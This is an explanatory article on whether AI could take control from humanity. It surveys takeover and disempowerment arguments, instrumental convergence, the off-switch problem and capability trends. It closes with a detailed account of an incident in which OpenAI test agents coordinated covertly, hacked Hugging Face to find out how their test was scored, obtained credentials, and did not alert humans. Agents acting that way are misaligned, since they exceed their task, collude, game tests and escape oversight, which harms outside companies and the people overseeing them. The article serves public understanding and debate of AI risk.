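# Could AI replace humanity as the dominant intelligence on Earth?

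## What would it mean for AI to become the dominant intelligence on Earth?

The dominant intelligence on Earth is the kind of mind that decides how the planet's resources are used when wishes conflict. Throughout recorded history, that has been the human mind. If people want a reservoir in a valley where otters live, they flood the valley. Writers and scientists have wondered since the nineteenth century whether machines could take over that position. The question became a public issue in May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

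Dominance here means control over outcomes, which intelligence alone does not bring. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still have no influence on where the next tournament takes place. Greater numbers don't bring control either, since chickens outnumber people by about three to one, but people decide how most of them live and die. The same is true of wide use, since hospitals can't function without electricity, but people decide how to run them.

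It is easiest to see who is in control when people and an AI system favour different outcomes. Suppose a power company lets an AI system choose which districts lose power in a shortage. The managers are in charge as long as they can overrule the system, even if they rarely do. But if they no longer understand the grid well enough to overrule it, or if switching the system off would black out the whole city, then the system is in control, even if the managers keep the formal right to decide. A law that requires a human signature is therefore weak evidence that a human decides.

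A kind of mind can be dominant without acting as a single agent. Humanity is dominant even though it spends a good deal of its effort fighting itself, and rival AI systems could likewise hold the decisive power collectively with no single system in command. If one government instead used obedient AI to overpower all the others, humans would still be the dominant intelligence, though perhaps only a few hundred of them would hold power. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the confusing name "dominance doctrine" for the expectation of such an outcome, in which a country or company keeps control of its AI and gains an unbeatable lead over its rivals.

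### Two routes and four ends

AI systems could become dominant through takeover, gaining control against the will of the people who held it. They could also become dominant through displacement, as people lose their roles in the economy, government and culture to machines that fill them better or more cheaply. Researchers call the loss of control through many small steps of displacement "gradual disempowerment". Either route could have several different outcomes for people.

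| What becomes of people | By takeover | By displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | AI systems kill everyone, deliberately or by taking what human life depends on | People lose the income and political weight that secured their food, land and energy, and die out |
| Alive without influence | Survivors live under a machine rule they never accepted and cannot end | Firms and governments run on machine decisions that people can no longer reverse |
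| Alive and well off without influence | The AI systems that seized power look after people | Machine industry keeps everyone in comfort, and human opinion changes nothing important |
| Still in charge | The attempt fails, or people regain control | Machines do most of the work, and people can still overrule them |

Anyone who ranks comfort above control may find the third row acceptable, but the comfort lasts only as long as the machines' aims include it. The line between this row and the bottom one is also blurry. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much or nearly all human work while people stay in the economy, if only as owners of capital and as consumers. Whether such people are still in charge depends on whether ownership gives them control, such as the power to dismiss managers, or only an income.

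Debates about AI often conflate the top row with the two below it. Amadori and colleagues call another of their camps the "extinction doctrine" but acknowledge that it includes forecasts in which people survive, either permanently subjugated or living on after civilisation collapses. They defend the label because extinction is the most common prediction in that camp and because they consider the other outcomes similar in magnitude and just as irreversible. They may be right, but the two claims rest on different facts, and someone could reasonably accept one and reject the other.

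People would lose control if AI systems came to make the decisions that count and people could not take those decisions back. The relevant evidence is how well the systems plan, persuade and evade oversight, and how heavily firms and ministries depend on them. Extinction is harder to show, because something would have to kill people everywhere, including those on remote islands and in bunkers. The systems would have to either aim at that or pursue something that human life cannot survive, and to outlast humanity they would need power stations and chip factories that run without human workers. The usual argument that loss of control would lead to extinction, set out by Amadori and colleagues, is that most goals require energy and computing hardware, so a system beyond human control would sooner or later divert the resources people live on. People could still lose control even if that premise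 were false. Extinction could also happen without AI ever being in control, for example if terrorists used an AI model to help make a weapon that killed everyone.

### Agents, alignment and self-improvement

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, where programmers type instructions to a computer. For example, an agent can go to an airline's site and try to book a flight, while a chatbot only suggests one.

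Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Misalignment is a difference between the two, and it requires no malice. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University says that an AI system told to collect data may break into websites to get data it could not otherwise reach. The person who gave the instruction assumed that the system would not break in, but never said so.

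Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. It does not exist yet. Many people who expect it soon think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement was under way in 2026 by the first definition but had not begun by the second.

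### From Butler to Bostrom

The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines displacing humanity as early as 1863, in "Darwin among the Machines", an essay for a New Zealand newspaper. He treated machines as a new line of evolution and predicted a time when they would "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected this to happen without a war, as people tended the machines, depended on them more each year and ended up as their servants.

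Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, returned to this idea in a 1951 talk. CBS News quotes his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing went on to say that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he credited Butler. Neither man explained how machines would make this leap in ability. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough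 to tell them how to keep it under control.

In 1997 the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick argued in *March of the Machines* that a machine takeover was all but inevitable. He expected financial incentives to drive automation and arms races to make weapons more autonomous, and he thought that any machines that happened to develop a will to survive would be the hardest to switch off. Its publicity predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen. Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant objected that computers are expressions of human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us." The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal.

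The main difference between the researchers' takeover scenarios and fiction is that the AI in them has no grievance. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers rise up against the people who exploit them, and most film robots since have had a similar grievance. In the researchers' scenarios, people die or lose power because a system is pursuing something else and they are in the way or are using what it needs. These scenarios also do not have to begin with robots. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the most destructive people in history were not the strongest, and did their damage by persuading others. In the displacement scenarios, nobody fights. The lack of resentful androids in 2026 is therefore not reassuring, though it does not show that any of the other scenarios is likely.

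### What AI systems can and cannot do in late 2026

AI agents can now do much skilled computer work that would take a person several hours, but not reliably. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to training by trial and error, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according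 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents are also weak at planning experiments and writing good software, and that work which looks finished can hide mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

METR measures the length of task that AI can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours. METR's research up to early 2025 found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, as Amadori and colleagues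 note, and Newsroom America puts the doubling time for more recent models closer to four months. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

People disagree about how well the chart describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads from it an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. But using companies' records of their own research, Naam gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam attributes the gap to the need for tests that a computer can grade, which favours tidy tasks, whereas real research is untidy. The 16-minute figure and the 46% success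 rate on far longer tasks both come from OpenAI's data, and they are consistent because they reflect different levels of reliability. The 16-minute figure is more relevant to a user who can't check the work, while one who can check it easily and run the task again may get hours of useful work.

Two statistical studies help show which parts of the chart to trust. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A jump from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less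 than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the pace of the trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

It is harder to measure how much AI research is now done by AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express reports that the factor was 1.9 on the company's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this does not mean that AI did 80% of the work. People still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant. In a response included in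 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's employees thought AI made them as much as twelve times faster, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, offer another explanation, finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth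 in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, does not explain it. Both could be right if the money was spent on things other than training compute. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is among the most alarmed, wants far more concrete evidence than the public has, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

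None of these figures measures control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, comes closer to that question. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

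## Does greater intelligence lead to control?

Gains in programming and mathematics affect who controls the planet only if ability brings control. The usual reason for expecting that it would is a comparison with other animals, which writers on AI call the second-species argument. Katja Grace and two co-authors set it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In outline:

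1. Humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will come to have cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.
3. Humans will therefore lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

The remark about value needs a further premise about what AI systems would do with their control.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's possible future with the present position of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). People harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forest for farmland and hunting for meat, not because they wanted to get rid of them. Bostrom thinks people have one advantage gorillas never had, since they design the machines and so make the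 first move. But he doubts that an off switch would be enough. In a 2015 talk, he pointed out that chimpanzees had good reasons to switch humanity off but never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he admits that it is "very far from airtight logic".

### Moths, plants and presidents

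Among animals, intelligence and dominance don't generally go together. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much cleverer than moths, but it would be odd to say that elephants dominate moths. Insects have very little intelligence, yet they live almost everywhere. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, give the example of plants, whose spread in the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers also reject the idea of a top species, since species depend on one another.

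Insects, like chickens, are numerous without being in control. Elephants are a harder case for the argument. A defender can reply that intelligence brings control only once it is sufficient for technology and long-range planning, and that below this threshold a bigger brain helps an elephant find water but gives it no control over moths. This is plausible, but it leaves humans as the only example of intelligence leading to control, and we can't tell from one example how much more control an even more intelligent species would have. The plants show that a species can destroy others without any intelligence, which offers little comfort to anyone worried about AI.

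"Cognitive ability" covers many different skills, and a calculator or a chess program is better than people at only one of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicts between people's values, which more research alone wouldn't resolve. But the argument that greater intelligence leads to control doesn't need a single scale. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a narrower version in 2020, in which AI systems become more capable than people at the kinds of tasks people use to maintain and exert control. Those tasks presumably include planning, running organisations, winning trust and developing weapons. On this version, current models' weakness at tasks that require judgment matters much more than a gold medal in mathematics does by itself.

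Winning people's trust may matter most for gaining control. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, then the most intelligent people aren't the most powerful: "The physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training it to write better code brings it much closer to gaining power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, with no single AI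 outthinking the world.

The weak link between intelligence and power among people doesn't tell us much about the effect of a much larger gap in intelligence. Presidents and physicists are all human, and the differences between them are small compared with the difference between a human and a gorilla. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but hardly any of them are short. One reader made a similar point in a comment on Patel's essay, asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The weak link among people does show, however, that an intelligent machine would still need some way to get people, or other machines, to act for it.

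Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the *New York Times* that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, writing in *Information Age* in 2025, answered that babies control their parents, though he granted that Hinton was broadly right. A baby can get its parents out of bed at night but can't stop the family moving to another city, and it has influence only because its parents care what happens to it. If alignment work produced AI systems that cared about people in the same way, people might keep a similar influence over much cleverer machines.

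### Was it ever individual intelligence?

People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. For most of that time they did not obviously dominate other species, and a person alone was vulnerable to predators such as leopards. Grace and her co-authors list the objection that human dominance may come more from sharing and storing information through culture and artefacts than from individual cognition. Walsh gives the example of a nuclear power station, which no single person knows how to build. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years. If he is right, outperforming every individual person would not be enough for an AI to outperform humanity collectively.

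Bostrom's account includes a role for culture. He holds that a modest advantage in general intelligence allowed people to develop language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have never developed more than simple tools. AI systems also start with much of human culture, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Another of Patel's readers commented that a single AI is in effect already a collective, since it can copy itself and pass on its memories.

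Much of what makes up human civilisation can't be acquired by reading. A model may know all of property law, but it owns no property, has no police force and holds no seat in a parliament. It may also lack the practical skill that experienced technicians use to keep a chip factory running. These limits make the second-species argument harder to complete, but they don't refute it. Any AI takeover would have to overcome human civilisation as a whole, including any AI tools that people still controlled.

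### Could AI win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could take control without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines systems of roughly human ability that come to rival humanity in population and resources. He estimates how large that population could be using a report by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, on how much computation advanced AI would need.

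Karnofsky assumed that around 2036 somebody would build a single system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. He put the cost of training it at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers perform, and the cost of running one copy at about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training would then be enough to run copies for a total of:

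10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky reasons that the number of copies could then grow into the billions as they earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to make each copy need less of it.

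The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run uses ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036. With her central figures for both, the result drops to about 3 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky says her full central forecast would give a larger number than his, because AI arrives later in it, after a much bigger training run.

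The date is the most outdated part of Karnofsky's argument. In 2022 he described 2036 as "soonish", but some developers now expect such systems within a few years. An earlier arrival weakens his argument in one respect, because it implies a smaller training run. If training took only 10²⁷ operations, which is closer to the scale of the largest runs of the mid-2020s, the same amount of computation could run about 300,000 copies for a year. If that training run had taken a hundred days, the same machines could run about a million copies at once. AI systems would then outnumber people only after a period of growth, during which people would still be making and selling the chips.

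His estimate of the computation needed to run the system looks more likely to hold up. By a common rule of thumb, a model with a trillion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for each step, needs about two trillion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At 10¹⁴ operations per second it would produce fifty tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks. Since late 2024, however, developers have got better answers by having models reason at length before replying, so matching one person's output may take far more computation than matching one person's speed. The assumption of a single all-round human-level system has also held up badly. Real systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and identical copies have identical weaknesses, so running a million copies of a model that plans experiments badly doesn't make up for its poor planning.

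Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. His argument depends most on this assumption. To the objection that rival companies and governments would all have AI and so keep one another in check, he replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems had different goals from humans and sided with each other. That is true, but the condition is demanding. The world's several hundred million left-handed people outnumber its soldiers, but nobody fears them as a group because they have no common cause.

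### A country in a data centre

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AIs that would be both numerous and more capable than people. Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. The computers that trained the AI could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though Amodei notes that the physical world may slow them down. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Three million copies at those speeds would do the thinking of 30 to 300 million people. The top of that range matches Karnofsky's figure, which was calculated differently.

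Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should make of a real country of 50 million such people that appeared around 2027. He thinks it would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence, if it chose to. That conclusion is hard to dispute given the country's population and abilities, but Amodei assumes that each of the 50 million is more capable than any statesman as well as any scientist. He therefore assumes the skills that Patel doubts will come from training on code. A country also has its own territory, whereas a model runs in a data centre that other people own and pay to power.

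### Intelligence and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their case on that kind of dependence. They argue in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" confuses capability with power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is how far it can change the world. An AI system may judge loans better than any banker, but it can't lend money until a bank gives it the authority. They use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

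Narayanan and Kapoor restated the view in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Everyday experience gives their view some support. People own much software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* notes that this doesn't generally seem to disempower them.

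The distinction shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, but it doesn't show that the outside limits will last. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits both are and should be external. The "should" is a recommendation, and banks and ministries can grant an AI system authority whenever it suits them. Some kinds of power also don't require permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which they expect to be slow. They mean people who misuse AI, but an AI agent acting against its operators' wishes wouldn't have to wait either. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

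Even an AI that gained enormous power might leave people with theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales points out that most discussion has tried to show that AI systems could seize vast power, and has neglected the further claim that humans would lose power as a result. A country can be far stronger than its neighbor without taking away the neighbor's power. Germany has been far stronger than Luxembourg for more than a century and occupied it in both world wars, but today Luxembourg governs itself. The difference in strength made the occupations possible, but it can't explain why they happened in 1914 and 1940 and not in 2026. Similarly, the second-species argument gives good reason to think that people could lose control to more capable machines, but doesn't by itself give any reason to think that they will. Whether they do depends on what the machines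 pursue and what people let them do, and Amodei accordingly treats "if it chose to" as the key question.

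## Would AI systems try to take control?

Developers are unlikely to ask an AI system to take over the world. The main reason to think a system might try anyway is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. People who want to open a bakery, cure malaria or win an election all need money and the freedom to act. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. A "goal" here is any outcome that a system's actions reliably steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything.

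The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build an AI system that pursues goals over long periods and chooses actions by their expected results.
2. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, and has more money, computing power and influence.
3. A system that plans well enough will therefore pursue these things without any instruction to do so.
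4. People can switch it off, retrain it or use the same resources for something else, so they are an obstacle to its plans.
5. If the system can remove that obstacle at little cost to its goal, it will.

Stuart Russell illustrates the incentive to resist shutdown with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the off switch raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the robot disables it. It does this without any fear of death, simply because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The incentive is tiny here, but it grows with the length of the task. At a 1% risk per day, a robot on a hundred-day project has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing without interruption, so disabling the switch raises its chance of success by 63 percentage points. A penalty for tampering equivalent to a five-point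 drop in the chance of success would deter the robot during the errand but not during the project.

*Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a 2023 assessment by AI Impacts, calls the wider case about powerful agents with bad goals the most suggestive of the arguments it considers, "though not watertight". It says the burden of proof should be high for an event as improbable as the destruction of everything.

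### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people who worry that AI would try to take control are confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people evolved to have that desire. AI never had to evolve, they argued, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

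This is a good answer to Warwick, who worried about machines that happened to develop a will to survive, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose robot disables the switch without having such a will. When Russell raised the example in an online debate that year, LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His reply holds if engineers can write down the machine's goal, which they can for a coffee robot, but nobody writes down the goals of a large language model.

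### Goals that nobody chose

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training starts with billions of meaningless numbers. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds the model behaves well, but the process has selected only its behaviour, and many different internal goals could produce the same behaviour in training. The developers don't choose among these goals, and nobody can yet read the numbers well enough to tell which ones the model has.

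Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it produced a species that likes sweet food and sex. Liking sugar used to go along with getting enough calories, but people later developed the technology to make calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar split between what an AI pursues and what it was trained for, once it is capable enough to get what it pursues in ways its training never covered. They think its goals would almost certainly be ones people wouldn't want, and by instrumental convergence nearly all such goals would give it a reason to take control.

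Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it when they dislike the result. But this only helps with problems that show up in tests. Amodei, who is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that a problem could arise in training and stay hidden in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

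The step from "nobody chose these goals" to "these goals are almost certainly bad" is harder to defend. Dog breeders also selected for behaviour without examining brains, and most of them got dogs that are fond of people. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that no dog has been intelligent enough to discover what else it might prefer. If so, neither comparison settles what training will produce.

### What the theorems prove

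In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. To illustrate the idea, suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other to a corridor with three rooms, any one of which it can then enter. If each of the four endings is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the corridor is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, it is better in 99 cases out of 100. Most goals favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single ending and staying on leads to many.

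The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One difficulty is that "power" in Turner's theorem means roughly having many options open. Someone who fills up the car before a trip is seeking power in this sense, so showing that an AI system would seek power doesn't show that it would try to overthrow a government.

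In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep later choices open. He found no such tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, which include gathering resources, and concluded that the result only weakly supports Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. Turner has warned against using his own theorem to forecast what trained systems will do, because it describes perfect planners and real models don't plan perfectly.

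The informal argument withstands these criticisms because it doesn't assume that goals are random. Amodei describes a version based on how models are trained. In this version, developers train a model on a wide variety of ambitious tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model could then develop a general preference for power, or a habit of reasoning its way towards power whenever it gets a task. Whether real training has this effect depends on the particular model, so a theorem about average goals can't settle it.

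### Between "can't happen" and "inevitable"

Amodei thinks that version is worth taking seriously but far from proven. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejects two opposite positions. The first is that AI systems will do what their makers train them to do, just as a robot vacuum cleaner won't start murdering people. He answers that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He thinks people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out wrong.

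Amodei thinks this second position assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Later training mostly selects among those characters. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

Amodei's own version of the worry is more modest. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player. Neither example depends on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's and Gallow's criticisms don't apply to them. But the examples show only that a disaster is possible,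 which is all he claims.

Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals makes no difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On The Adolescence of Technology* as saying that writers imagine an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would act the same way, since resources help with all of them. That seems right, but Amodei was also making a point about how a system pursues its goals, since an accountant who wants money, promotion and a quiet life may still refuse to falsify the books.

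Mowshowitz replies to this second point that a system guided by virtues or rules would also find it good to become more powerful. He expects the psychological quirks of today's models to disappear as they improve. But a system that gains power only in ways its rules permit won't take over if the rules forbid it, and his prediction about the quirks is about systems nobody has built yet. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) more fairly objects that Amodei hardly argues for his recent claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

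### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

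The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, and OpenAI meant them to work alone and without the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, accounted for only about 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that it uses in its public products. Many of the tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

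Agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training in May. One OpenAI team noticed this later that month, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to delete the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

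On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and a few agents coordinated hundreds of others. They also developed customs for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. Many agents followed these customs sensibly, though coordination sometimes broke down.

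METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. The agents had found a way to produce the code for any task within about four hours. But a paper on ExploitGym led them to expect an automated scorer that would reject codes obtained by cheating, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. METR used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. The scorer didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the codes they already had.

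Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Hardly any considered alerting a human, and METR found none that tried.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

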